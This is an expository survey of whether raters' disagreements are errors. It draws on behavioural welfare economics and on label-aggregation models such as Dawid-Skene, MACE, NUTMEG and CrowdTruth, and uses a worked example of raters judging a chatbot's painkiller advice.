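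The analyst also can't assume that people choose well after being taught. Bernheim reports an experiment, run with Ambuehl and Lusardi, in which a lesson on compound interest improved people's knowledge and moved their valuations in the right direction on average. The lesson didn't leave them better off overall, because they were responding to its motivational rhetoric and changed their valuations indiscriminately. A designer who trains raters and then treats their new answers as correct runs the same risk.

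In the painkiller case, the participant who was judging the user's message clearly meets the first condition, and asking again with the task explained would test the second. The nurse doesn't meet the first condition, so her answer isn't a mistake. If the correct safe limit was on the screen, the answer from the participant who had the wrong limit in mind conflicts with available information. If that participant had never come across the correct limit, the answer rests on a false belief but isn't a mistake by this definition. The designer therefore partly determines whose answers can count as mistakes by choosing what to put on the screen.

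### Choosing badly among options understood

A participant can understand the options and still hit the wrong key. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by separating how a person understands the options from how they select one. Let X be the available options and I the person's information. F(y | x, I) gives the probabilities of the consequences y if the person picks x, and u measures how good the person considers those prospects. The best choice is the x in X that maximizes u(F(· | x, I)).

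In a characterization failure, the person has the wrong idea of X or F. In an optimization failure, the person has both right but doesn't find or pick the best option, as when a rater presses the wrong key or loses track while comparing two long replies. The formula allows a third kind, judgment failure, in which the person pursues an objective other than u. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove a judgment failure, because such claims usually turn out to be about consequences the person overlooked. On their account, a company that calls the nurse's answer an error of judgment is just disagreeing with her.

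They also prefer the word "improvable" to "mistaken". Skimming may be a sensible shortcut for a rater who has 200 replies to read, even though someone with more time could choose better on her behalf.

Optimization failures are harder to detect than misunderstandings. In experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions, Bernheim and colleagues compared three ways of finding improvable choices. Most decisions were about lotteries. Others looked similar but involved no risk, so one option was objectively better and the researchers could see who had chosen badly.

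The first method was to check whether people understood the options. Misunderstanding was a reliable sign of trouble, but the check missed a substantial share of the bad choices in the risk-free tasks. The second was to ask people how confident they were in their choice. Many reported low confidence because the lottery might turn out badly, or because they found the options about equally good, so low confidence often didn't mean they thought they had chosen poorly. The third was to see whether a puzzling pattern in the lottery choices also appeared in the risk-free tasks, where it had to be an error. It did, but largely because people mistook the risk-free tasks for lotteries. Among people who weren't confused, the pattern was much weaker.

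The methods also gave contradictory results for two of the patterns, caution about small bets and the common ratio effect. In the common ratio effect, people prefer a certain prize to a larger one that is only probable, but switch when the chances of winning each shrink in the same proportion. Checking people's understanding gave no reason to class either pattern as an error. Matching across tasks classed both as errors, while low confidence suggested that the people who didn't show the patterns were the ones making a mistake.

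Rating chatbot replies is a different task, but the confidence result is a warning for designers who ask raters how sure they are. A rater may be unsure because both replies are good, and discarding her answer would remove an accurate report that the two are close in quality. Bernheim and colleagues consider it worse to discard a sound choice than to miss a bad one, partly because an analyst can combine several tests and partly because they think overruling people requires strong proof. The second reason is a value judgment, and a company building a filter for dangerous medical advice might weigh the two risks differently.

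### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues object to a broader practice that they call preference purification. The analyst treats inconsistent choices as products of faulty reasoning, works out what the person would have chosen without those faults, and measures welfare by that. They argue that this treats a human being as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. The agent has complete and consistent preferences, and the shell distorts them when the person chooses.

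They test this idea with the example of Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. Purification assumes that SuperReasoner would choose the same food however the two were displayed. But he may know everything about the health benefits of fruit and the pleasure of cake and still find no correct way to weigh one against the other. If so, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is more prominent, and removing every error from Joe's thinking might leave his choices as inconsistent as before.

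Psychology doesn't supply the missing agent either. Some economists appeal to the theory that the mind has a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one. Infante and colleagues reply that nothing in the theory implies that the slow system has consistent preferences. They add, following Kahneman, that consistent choices need a psychological explanation just as much as inconsistent ones do.

Their most detailed case is the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. Expected utility theory, which rates a gamble by the probability-weighted average of the values of its prizes, rules out that combination. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed estimating how much a person's choices over- or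 underweight each probability, then recalculating with the true probabilities. Infante and colleagues ask where the error was. Someone who has just read that an outcome has a 1% chance will give that figure if asked, so choosing as if the odds were different doesn't show that the person has them wrong.

The statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of the theory, himself made the pair of choices it rules out. He then redescribed the gambles as draws from 100 lottery tickets, saw that 89 of the tickets made no difference to either choice, and reversed one of his answers, feeling that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see no fault in that, but they point out that he did it by asking himself a third question and trusting that answer more than the first two. A different train of thought might have led him to reverse the other answer. It would take experiments to find out whether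 most people would reverse either one.

The objection is strong against anyone who assumes that a complete set of preferences lies under the inconsistencies. It is much weaker against evidence of a specific misunderstanding. Infante and colleagues themselves accept that some choices are mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity because the tariffs are confusing. Similarly, we can establish that the rater missed the word "worse" without assuming an inner agent. But the objection does apply in the third case, where she read everything, if a designer purifies her preferences by treating the majority of her three answers as her real preference.

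They would allow the same calculation under another description, which they call regularisation. A researcher who maps unemployment may have to assign one home address to people who have two, without claiming to have discovered where they really live. Similarly, a designer can reduce conflicting answers to one label because the training method requires one. The designer's judgment is then visible as a choice of model, but the designer gives up the claim to have corrected anyone's error.

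One of their main targets is the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who recommends purifying preferences when measuring welfare. But Hausman treats preferences as evidence of what is good for people, and doesn't think welfare consists in satisfying them. He can therefore reply that if people mostly choose in their own interest, what they would choose without a particular false belief is useful evidence, whether or not that preference exists in their minds.

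The reply works where the analyst can identify the false belief. It doesn't help with the cake and the fruit, since Hausman agrees that sound reasoning may leave two options unranked. Another drawback is that an analyst who treats preferences as mere evidence needs a separate idea of what is good for people.

### Desires that don't add up to a ranking

Infante and colleagues count Bernheim and Rangel among the purifiers, because their method also discards suspect choices and ranks options only where the remaining choices agree. In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2021) accepts most of the critique but defends Bernheim and Rangel's method against it.

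Thoma starts from a dilemma for purifiers. It is psychologically implausible that people already have purified preferences, but if these preferences are what people would want under ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what those people want now. Someone who knew everything already published would not want to read and learn, but that has no bearing on whether that person should read today.

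The solution is to base welfare on people's desires about features of the options, which come before their preferences. The rater wants replies to be accurate, brief and careful. She has no ready-made ranking of A and B, and forms one when asked by weighing these desires against each other. If her desires don't fix exact weights, one wording of the question can lead her to A and another to B, and both results can be acceptable. If she prefers A to a refusal under every wording, A probably serves her desires better however she weighs them. The rule then doesn't need to assume an inner rational agent, and it correctly leaves A and B unranked.

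This seems right when the choices conflict. It is less reliable when they agree, because the wordings have to vary enough to bring out different desires. A tired rater paid by the item may choose the shorter reply under all three wordings, and the rule would then unambiguously rank brevity above care.

Thoma wants a high burden of proof before anyone calls a choice a mistake, but the analyst has to decide how high. Thoma also concedes that even a well-founded correction is a kind of paternalism, since it overrides people's choice of means to serve their ends. Those who defer to people out of respect for their autonomy do so even when people are wrong about what is good for them, so it isn't obvious why they should stop when people are wrong about how to get it.

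### Humility about other people's ends

Bernheim also distinguishes ends from means. He defers to people's "direct judgments", which are about things they want for their own sake. He defers to their "indirect judgments", which are about how to get those things, only when they are correctly informed. Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, doubts that this distinction is clear enough to rely on heavily. Norma wants the box with the apples, but she probably wants apples because they taste good or are healthy. She may want a good snack for the sake of a good afternoon, and a good afternoon for the sake of a good life. If only the most general goals count as ends, almost every choice is a means, and an official could overrule nearly all of Norma's choices while claiming to respect her ends.

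Whether the nurse's answer counts as a mistake depends on the level. If she objects to doses without a referral because she wants users to be safe, evidence that referrals make no difference to safety would make her answer a mistake. If she thinks a machine shouldn't give out doses on its own, whatever the consequences, the same evidence is irrelevant. A designer who picks the level without consulting her has therefore decided whether she is wrong. In this case, the designer can simply ask her whether she would still object if referrals made no difference to safety.

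Sunstein replaces the distinction with a working presumption. Outsiders should treat each person as the best judge of their own well-being, as long as that person is adequately informed and sufficiently free of biases. The case for humility is that reasonable people care about different things and usually know more about their own lives than any official does. (How people actually behave when they get to correct others is a separate, empirical question.)

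But the presumption also gives outsiders more room to question a person's choice than Bernheim does. Sunstein allows them to rebut it if the person's ends will make their life go badly, and holds that some lives may be objectively bad. "Adequately" and "sufficiently" are also open to interpretation. A designer could require raters to have read the whole reply, or to have a degree in pharmacy, and each requirement would produce a different set of valid answers.

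The presumption applies to people's choices about their own lives. A rater who compares chatbot replies is usually judging on behalf of strangers, and knowing her own tastes gives her no special authority on what is good for them. The tests for misreading still apply, because they concern only what she understood. Deferring to her judgment needs a different justification, such as her knowledge of medicine or the designer's promise that the data will represent what people like her think.

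## Statistical models that estimate who made errors

Welfare economists look for evidence of what a person understood before calling their choice a mistake. Most annotation projects don't collect that evidence. They have a table of each rater's answers and need one label for each item. Statisticians have built models that estimate each rater's reliability from this table by comparing raters across many items.

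The best-known model began in medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often individual observers make errors in patient records when nobody knows the patient's true answer. The problem looks circular. If we knew the true answers, we could count each observer's errors, and if we knew the error rates, we could work out which answers to trust. Dawid and Skene start with a guess and improve it:

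1. Guess each item's label, for instance from the share of raters who chose it.
2. Treat the guesses as true and calculate how often each rater agrees with them. This is the rater's estimated accuracy.
3. Guess the labels again, giving more weight to the raters with higher accuracy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The full model gives each rater a separate error rate for each true label. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, study a simpler version with a single accuracy p per rater. In this version, a yes from a rater multiplies the odds that the true label is yes by p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns this into a weighted vote, in which each rater's weight is

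ln(p/(1 − p)).

A rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85. A rater who is right 50% of the time has a weight of zero, because they are equally likely to say yes whichever label is true.

The model assumes that every item has one true label and that raters err independently, so once we know an item's true label, one rater's answer doesn't help us predict another's.

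### Five raters and six questions

Suppose five raters answer six questions about the chatbot's reply on painkillers. The first three questions are factual and the other three depend on values. Rater 4 is the nurse.

| Question | Raters 1, 2 and 3 | Raters 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the dose correct? | yes | yes |
| Does the reply name the right ingredient? | yes | yes |
| Does the reply mention alcohol? | no | no |
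| Is it acceptable to give a dose without a referral? | yes | no |
| Should the reply have asked about other medicines first? | no | yes |
| Should the reply have opened with an overdose warning? | no | yes |

The algorithm first sets the probability of each answer to its share of the vote. Everyone agrees on the factual questions, so the shared answer starts at 100%. On the disputed questions, the answer of raters 1 to 3 starts at 60%. The estimated accuracy of raters 1 to 3 is then the average of three 100s and three 60s, or 80%. For raters 4 and 5, it is the average of three 100s and three 40s, or 70%. These accuracies give weights of 1.39 and 0.85. The weighted vote on a disputed question is therefore 3 × 1.39 against 2 × 0.85, which raises the probability of the first group's answer to 92%.

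| Round | Accuracy of raters 1–3 | Accuracy of raters 4–5 | Probability of the answer of raters 1–3 on disputed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 60% |
| 1 | 80% | 70% | 92% |
| 2 | 96% | 54% | 99.99% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 50% | almost 100% |

By the third round, raters 4 and 5 have an accuracy of 50% and a weight of zero, so their votes no longer count on any question, including the factual ones they answered correctly. The full model, with its separate error rates, reaches the same result. Raters 4 and 5 say yes two times out of three whether raters 1 to 3 say yes or no, so if the answers of raters 1 to 3 are the truth, a yes from either of the other two carries no information about it.

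Gao and Zhou call raters with 50% accuracy spammers and describe their information as useless. But raters 4 and 5 gave identical answers to all six questions, which two people tossing coins would have only a 1 in 64 chance of doing. The model doesn't account for this agreement because it assumes that raters depart from the true label independently, not for a shared reason. A designer can detect such agreement by checking whether the raters with low estimated accuracy give the same answers as one another.

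If only two of the questions were factual and four disputed, raters 4 and 5 would end with an accuracy of 33% and a weight of −0.69. The model would then count a "no" from the nurse as evidence for "yes". This is sensible for a rater who has confused the two buttons, but when the nurse confirms a correct dose, it slightly lowers the model's estimated probability that the dose is correct.

The algorithm treats raters 1 to 3 as the accurate ones because they outnumber raters 4 and 5. If it started from the answers of raters 4 and 5, it would give those two an accuracy of 100% and the other three 50%, and its estimates would stop changing. The table of answers is 64 times as probable under the first solution as under the second, but only because the first treats two raters as guessers and the second treats three. A third solution reverses every label and every accuracy in the first, and it fits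 equally well. Gao and Zhou exclude it by assuming that raters are right more than half the time on average. This assumption is much weaker than the assumption that the nurse's questions have one true answer.

### When weighting helps

The Dawid-Skene model can be far more accurate than a majority vote when it fits the task. Suppose 10,000 raters label items that each have one true answer, and 100 of the raters are always right while the rest guess. A majority vote gets about 16% of the items wrong, by Gao and Zhou's analysis. Given enough items, the model can identify the 100 experts because they consistently agree with one another, and its error rate becomes very small.

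Gao and Zhou also give an example, with no conflict of values, in which a majority vote does better than the model. There are two types of item, one common and one rare. Half the raters are right 80% of the time on the common type and guess on the rare type, and the other half do the reverse. Suppose 100 items out of 10,000 are rare. The specialists in the rare type guess on 99% of the items, so the model gives them almost no weight and relies on people who are guessing when it judges the rare items. A majority vote's errors shrink exponentially as raters are added, but the model still has a substantial chance of getting many of the rare items wrong. Similarly, if most raters mainly judge computer code, the model could give almost no weight to a pharmacist's answers on the few questions about medicines.

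Dawid-Skene also tends to be overconfident. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) tested, on 39 datasets labelled by people, whether labels that a method gives with, say, 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. On average, confidence and accuracy differed by 13.6 percentage points for Dawid-Skene, which was overconfident, and by 12.0 points for majority voting, which was underconfident when vote shares were read as probabilities. Dawid-Skene was also overconfident when language models replaced human raters.

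Singer and colleagues prove that the ideal weighted vote is perfectly calibrated when raters behave as its model assumes. Overconfidence in practice therefore suggests that raters don't behave that way or that the estimated accuracies are off. A standard correction, temperature scaling, makes all the probabilities less extreme by an amount fitted on items with known labels. It reduced the Dawid-Skene gap to 5.9 points. It would also lower the 99.99% in the example, but it never changes which label is most probable, so raters 4 and 5 would still lose every disputed question. For value-laden questions, the designer can supply those known labels only by taking a side.

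### Modelling carelessness directly

*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) addresses a problem on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, where some workers answered quickly without looking in order to earn more. MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) assumes that, with probability θ, a rater looks at the item and gives the true label. Otherwise, the rater picks an answer according to a personal pattern that doesn't depend on the item. Someone with a θ of 0.6 who answers yes whenever they aren't looking will be right on every item whose true label is yes, and on 60% of the rest.

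The model therefore allows for a careless rater who gives the right answer by luck. But it assumes that anyone who looks at the item gives the true label. Hovy and colleagues admit that this isn't realistic, and they accept it to keep the model simple enough to learn from unreliable data. As a result, the model treats any answer that conflicts with the inferred label as carelessness, even if it came from a misreading, a false belief or a considered objection.

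In the five-rater example, the best-fitting θ for raters 4 and 5 is zero if the answers of raters 1 to 3 are the true labels. Under MACE, this would mean that the nurse never looked at a question, although she may have read the replies more carefully than anyone else.

Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three language tasks with answers supplied by experts: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, putting events in order, and picking the right sense of a word. In each task, the correlation between θ and the share of items a rater got right was 0.90 or 0.91, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for how often a rater agreed with others. The gain in correct labels was smaller. MACE raised accuracy over a majority vote from 90% to 93% on the first task and from 93% to 94% on the second, and a majority vote was already 99% right on the third. None of these tasks asked about values, so the results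 support using θ to find unreliable raters only where experts can settle the answer.

MACE can also leave out the items with the least certain labels. When it labelled only the most certain 75% of items, its accuracy reached 98% on the first two tasks. In the example, this option wouldn't set the disputed questions aside for a closer look. Once the model treats raters 4 and 5 as unreliable, the three remaining raters agree completely, so the disputed questions come out as certain as the factual ones.

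Simply removing the raters who agree least with the others is worse than keeping everyone and adjusting their weights, as MACE does. Hovy and colleagues point out that removal always raises the measured agreement, however good the removed raters were, and that there is no natural place to stop until only one rater is left. Measuring how well filters catch raters who are known to have been careless requires separate experiments.

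### One true label per group

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) changes one assumption in MACE by letting each item have a different true label for each group of raters. A rater who looks at the item gives their own group's label. The designer specifies which group each rater belongs to, and the model estimates the labels and each rater's θ.

If the designer puts raters 1 to 3 in one group and raters 4 and 5 in another, every rater agrees with their own group on all six questions, so the model can rate all five as reliable. It returns the same labels for both groups on the factual questions and opposite labels on the disputed ones. If there were many more questions and rater 5 misclicked on a few, the model could still classify those answers as errors, provided enough other members of their group had answered the same questions.

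Ivey and colleagues tested this on simulated data, where they knew each annotator's true opinion. They created 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and 500 items with two possible labels. The share of items on which the groups held opposite opinions ranged from 0 to 100%. Each annotator had their own rate of careless answers, and the average rate ranged from 0 to 25%. The models received only five labels per item, or about 17 per annotator.

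As the groups disagreed on more items, majority voting, Dawid-Skene and MACE kept recovering the majority's opinions but increasingly got the minority's wrong. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' opinions. Its estimates of annotators' competence correlated with their true competence at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.58 for MACE. That average includes simulations in which the groups disagreed on most items, where a model that assumes one correct answer per item is bound to fail, so the gap would probably be smaller in a dataset with few disputed items.

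The minority's labels were still less accurate than the majority's, mainly because there was less data. With five labels per item and a 20% minority, about a third of the items have no minority label. NUTMEG can fill such a gap by averaging the minority's estimated labels on other items that the majority labeled the same way, but this ignores what the item is about. In a further simulation, the groups disagreed on 20% of items and 10% of answers were careless. When the minority made up 30% of the annotators, five labels per item were enough for NUTMEG to get 92% of the minority's opinions right, compared with 80% for copying the majority's true opinion. When the minority made up 10%, NUTMEG needed more than 15 labels per item to reach 92%.

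NUTMEG also underestimated disagreement between the groups when they differed on nearly everything and overestimated it when they differed on almost nothing. In the second case, the model treats some careless answers from the minority as the minority's opinion. A designer who uses it to find out whether two groups disagree at all will probably get an estimate of some disagreement either way.

Ivey and colleagues generated the data for these simulations from NUTMEG's own assumptions, so the results show that NUTMEG works when those assumptions hold. Every attentive simulated annotator agreed with their group, and careless annotators answered at random.

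Results with real raters were mixed. Ivey and colleagues used POPQUORN, a dataset in which annotators of known age, gender, race and education rated how polite or offensive texts were. They trained a language model on labels from each method and measured how well it predicted the answers of new annotators in each group. For politeness, training on NUTMEG's labels gave better predictions than training on majority votes, on MACE's labels or on all the original answers. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly.

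The politeness result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the answers NUTMEG discounted were errors. The test compared NUTMEG's output with the new annotators' answers, including any careless ones, so a better score means a better prediction of what each group tends to answer. Ivey and colleagues also dropped groups that had supplied 5% of the labels or less, to make sure the rest had enough data, so the test didn't include the smallest minorities.

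### Who belongs together

The designer's choice of groups can determine who counts as being in error. Every row of this table uses the same answers from the five-rater example.

| Groups | What the model makes of the raters | Labels on the disputed questions |
|---|---|---|
| All five together | 4 and 5 look careless | one set, from raters 1–3 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5 | everyone looks reliable | two opposite sets |
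| 1, 2, 4 and 3, 5 | 4 looks careless, and 3 and 5 contradict each other | one set from raters 1 and 2, and close to a tie in the other group |
| Each rater alone | no way to detect carelessness | whatever each rater answered |

The third row could arise if the designer grouped raters by age and the nurse was the same age as raters 1 and 2. Her answers would again count as noise, even though the model was built to preserve dissent. In the last row her answers don't count as noise, but neither do those of a rater who answers without looking, because other raters' answers can't be used to detect this. Between these extremes, making the groups smaller protects more dissent but catches fewer errors.

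Demographic groups are often a poor guide to what individuals think. Xu and Jurgens review studies in which demographic traits explained few of the differences between annotators on less socially charged tasks, and others in which adding such traits to a model improved it little. In one study, moral values influenced judgments of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background did. Ivey and colleagues read through the offensiveness data and also concluded that the differences between annotators didn't follow demographic lines. Some annotators objected to an encouraging remark because it was vulgar, while others accepted an unkind one because they took it as sarcasm. Such differences may well be genuine dissent, but NUTMEG can only treat them as carelessness.

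The designer could instead group raters by how they answer, which Ivey and colleagues suggest but did not test. This would correctly put the nurse with rater 5. But it would also group together people who always press the first button, and NUTMEG would report the first button as that group's sincere opinion. A shared misreading causes the same problem even when the groups are demographic. If the designer translates the instructions badly into Spanish, Spanish speakers may all make the same mistake, and the model will treat that mistake as their point of view.

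Xu and Jurgens describe newer models that don't use group labels. These models predict each annotator's answers separately, either by giving every annotator a small model of their own or by representing annotators as points in a space where people who answer alike are close together. This preserves a lone dissenter's view if the dissenter has labelled enough items. One-off slips mostly don't affect the predictions, because nothing about the item predicts them. But the models will learn to reproduce an annotator's habitual misreadings as well as their convictions, because both are equally predictable.

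### Testing whether one shared truth is plausible

It would help to know whether a task has one shared truth before choosing a model that assumes it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* proposes a way to check. It starts from the idea, standard in psychology and survey research, that an observed answer is a true value plus an error. It then splits the variation in labels into four components:

- item difficulty, which makes an item confusing for everybody;
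- rater tendency, such as being strict or inexpert on all items;
- passing noise, such as tiredness, which makes the same rater answer differently on another occasion;
- stable alignment, where raters consistently read items in their own way and some pairs of raters therefore understand each other better than others do.

Dawid-Skene allows for neither item difficulty nor alignment. To compare the two, the researchers used a dataset called VariErr, in which four annotators labelled 500 items, explained their labels and later judged whether their own and one another's labels and explanations made sense. For each judgment, they modelled the log-odds that the judge accepts the label as

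average + labeler effect + judge effect + item effect + pair effect.

The pair effect measures whether this judge accepts this labeler's work more often than expected from the judge's general leniency and the labeler's general quality. If the item effects vary far more than the others, disagreement comes mainly from difficult items, and one shared truth is plausible. If the labeler and pair effects vary far more than the item effects, individual truths are a better description.

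The table gives the results, with the variances turned into acceptance rates. The average acceptance rate was about 90%.

| Source | Variance | Acceptance rate one standard deviation below and above average |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 | 76% and 97% |
| Item | 0.94 | 78% and 96% |
| Pair of labeler and judge | 0.23 | 86% and 94% |
| Labeler | 0.02 | 89% and 92% |

The researchers conclude that individual truths describe the task better, but by their own criterion the evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The item variance is four times the pair variance, and the labeler variance is close to zero. The conclusion depends mostly on differences between the judges, some of whom accepted nearly everything while others were choosy. The judges may have had different standards of reasoning, or they may just have understood "makes sense" differently, like the psychiatrists who read one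 scale in two ways. In four of the 16 pairs, annotators judged their own work. If people favour their own labels, these pairs raise the pair variance even without any shared outlook. With only four annotators, all the estimates except the one for items are rough.

Suppose we apply the check to the five-rater example, and each rater accepts any answer that matches their own. Raters in the same camp then accept all of each other's answers, and raters in opposite camps accept half. Dawid-Skene modelled this pattern as random answering, but the pair effect captures it. The item effect is also large, because raters accept every answer to the factual questions and only 52% of the answers to the disputed ones. In the model, this gap would count as difficulty, although nobody found the disputed questions hard.

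The confusion gets worse when disputes are rare. With 90 factual questions and ten disputed ones, the two camps would accept 90% of each other's answers, so the pair effect would shrink. The disputed questions would still stand out as much as before. A designer who relied on the check would therefore conclude that there is one shared truth with a few difficult items, and would go back to a model that discards the nurse's answers.

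Even a clear pair effect would be evidence rather than proof that two annotators share a point of view. The researchers note that a shared shortcut, the same training or the same expertise could also align them.

The estimate of passing noise has a more basic flaw. Measuring it requires each person to label the same item at least twice, but the annotators labelled each item only once. The researchers instead scored each label twice, first by whether it matched the consensus and then by also considering whether the annotator later stood by their explanation, and treated the two scores as repeated measurements. The variance between them, 0.05, reflects the difference between the scoring rules and doesn't measure tiredness or distraction. The second rule also records no error when an annotator departs from the consensus and later rejects their own explanation, even though taking back an answer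 is a clear sign that it was a mistake.

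## Tests of filters that remove careless raters

Filters for careless raters are hard to test because researchers often discard the raters these filters should catch. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) considered 22 datasets and found only two that still included enough raters whom a separate quality check had marked as careless. They used these two datasets to see which raters the common filters remove.

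Both datasets consist of opinions. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the US judge the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. The researchers marked 19 raters as careless, for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) surveyed 207 Mechanical Turk workers about their working conditions. Two of the researchers checked the written answers for incoherent text, words copied from the question and identical text in several submissions. In this dataset, 40 workers count as careless.

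Fleisig and colleagues ranked the raters in three ways, using only the raters' answers: by MACE's estimate of each rater's competence, by each rater's average agreement with every other rater (corrected for chance), and by a score called CrowdTruth. They then removed the lowest-ranked raters, a few more each time, and compared the results with those from removing raters at random.

### How CrowdTruth scores a rater

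Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, wanted a score that doesn't blame raters for disagreeing about unclear items. They multiply two numbers. One is the rater's average agreement with each other rater. The other is the rater's similarity to everyone else's answers added together. On a yes-or-no question where a others gave the same answer and b gave the opposite one, the first number is a/(a + b) and the second is

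a/√(a² + b²).

In the painkiller case, 70 raters said yes and 30 said no. The method first weights all raters equally, then repeats the calculation with more weight on those who scored well the first time. It also weights the answer options, but the table leaves that out.

| Answer | Agreement with each other rater | Similarity to the rest combined | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
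| Yes | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| No | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

When raters label many items, CrowdTruth gives more weight to the items they agree on. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) gives the example of 20 raters, 19 of whom choose A while one chooses B. The lone rater scores zero on the item, which counts almost fully because 90% of pairs of raters agree on it. If the 20 had split evenly, only 47% of pairs would agree, and the item would count about half as much. CrowdTruth therefore penalizes a rater who disagrees with everyone else more than one who takes a side when raters are divided.

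### Whom the filters removed

The first measure in the experiment was classification accuracy, the share of raters the filter correctly sorts as careless or careful. Removing nobody scores 85% on the chatbot conversations and 81% on the worker survey, because most raters were careful. A filter beats these scores only if more than half of the people it removes are careless.

On the chatbot conversations, MACE and average agreement did better than removing nobody as long as they removed fewer than 10% of raters. They did best when they removed 2 to 4%, which is two to five people, so at least 14 of the 19 careless raters stayed in. CrowdTruth soon did worse than removing nobody. On the worker survey, no filter did better than removing nobody at any cutoff, so at least half of the workers removed at each cutoff were people Huang's team had not marked as careless.

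Fleisig and colleagues also measured how much variety the filters left in the answers. CrowdTruth reduced it fastest, although its designers had set out to preserve disagreement. Less variety can be an improvement if the lost answers were random, so the distance from the true average is a more telling measure. For each item, this is the difference between the average answer of the remaining raters and the average answer of everyone who passed the original checks. After removing about 5% of raters, all the filters moved the data further from the true average. In the painkiller case, dropping the ten raters with the lowest CrowdTruth scores on that one question would remove only people who said no, raising the share of yes answers from 70% to 78%.

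### Careless raters who repeat one answer

Most of the careless raters had scores and answer patterns much like everyone else's. The few who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, but agreement-based filters work best against people who click at random.

Simulations confirmed the mismatch. When the simulated careless raters answered at random, all three filters did clearly better than removing nobody. When they always gave the dataset's most common answer, average agreement and CrowdTruth did worse than removing nobody, because such raters agree with many others. MACE caught every such rater in the chatbot data but failed on the worker survey. Most questions in that survey had the same most common answer, so the simulated raters matched MACE's estimate of the truth better than sincere workers did.

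The finding about real raters is partly circular because Aroyo and colleagues had marked people as careless for giving one label throughout, and the repetitive group shows up most clearly in their data. Someone who sincerely found all 350 conversations harmless would look the same. The true average depends on the same markings, which Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge could be wrong. The 2 to 4% and 5% figures come from only two datasets, so they are a reason for caution about removing raters but are too limited to serve as standard cutoffs.

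### Checks that don't depend on the opinion

Fleisig and colleagues suggest adding other signals, such as time spent and test questions with known answers. The nurse can pass these checks and still say no. But the checks also miss some careless raters and flag some careful ones.

The simplest filter is the attention check, a question that tells participants which answer to select. Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, tested one for the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, in surveys with more than 60,000 interviews. They called respondents bogus if they took the survey more than once, reported living abroad, gave several written answers unrelated to the questions, or approved of everything. These respondents made up 4 to 7% of the samples that anyone could sign up for, and 1% of the samples recruited by post from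 random addresses.

Of the bogus respondents, 84% passed the attention check and 87% did not answer unusually fast. On the crowdsourcing platform, they took a median of 701 seconds, compared with 489 for the others, according to the Pew Research Center report's chapter on these checks. Many seem to have worked hard to give answers that would earn them the payment.

The people the usual checks caught had ordinary opinions. The Pew Research Center team reported that between 51% and 58% of them approved of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health care law, compared with 56% of the whole sample. Among bogus respondents, 84% approved. Some of that gap comes from counting people who approve of everything as bogus, but even without them, 80% of those who took the survey more than once approved of the law. A researcher who removes only the people caught by the usual checks will see little change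 in the results and may wrongly conclude that careless answers do no harm.

Failing an attention check doesn't prove carelessness either. In *The Issue of Noncompliance in Attention Check Questions*, Silber found that 61% of those who failed seemed to have done so deliberately. Some respondents considered such checks controlling or annoying, and more people passed when the researchers gave a reason for the check. Someone who fails deliberately may have read the check closely and be protesting against it.

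Attention checks can also change who is left in the sample. *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries* reports that 24% of the respondents who reached its second check failed it, and that failures were common in Brazil, India and Türkiye and much rarer in Romania, Uruguay and the United Kingdom. The researchers count removing these people as a gain in data quality, but it also reduces the weight of some countries' views unless the researchers correct for it. In *Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology*, the 33 people who failed repeated checks differed from the 919 who passed every check on eight of ten questionnaires, including those on anxiety, ADHD and autism. The checks may screen out people with these traits, or the people who failed may just have answered the questionnaires carelessly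 too.

Time limits have similar problems. Rettig and Blom (2024) note that very fast answers are a good sign of inattention, but that researchers have struggled to find a cutoff that separates attentive people from inattentive ones. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 41.5% of workers said that when a task has a minimum time, they do other things until it has passed, and 22.4% said a requester had unfairly rejected their work for being too quick.

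Repeated answers suggest carelessness only if the batch includes items that no attentive person would answer the same way. If all 20 replies in a batch give correct doses, a careful rater may well accept all 20. Kennedy and colleagues therefore asked seven approval questions about figures as different as Vladimir Putin and Angela Merkel.

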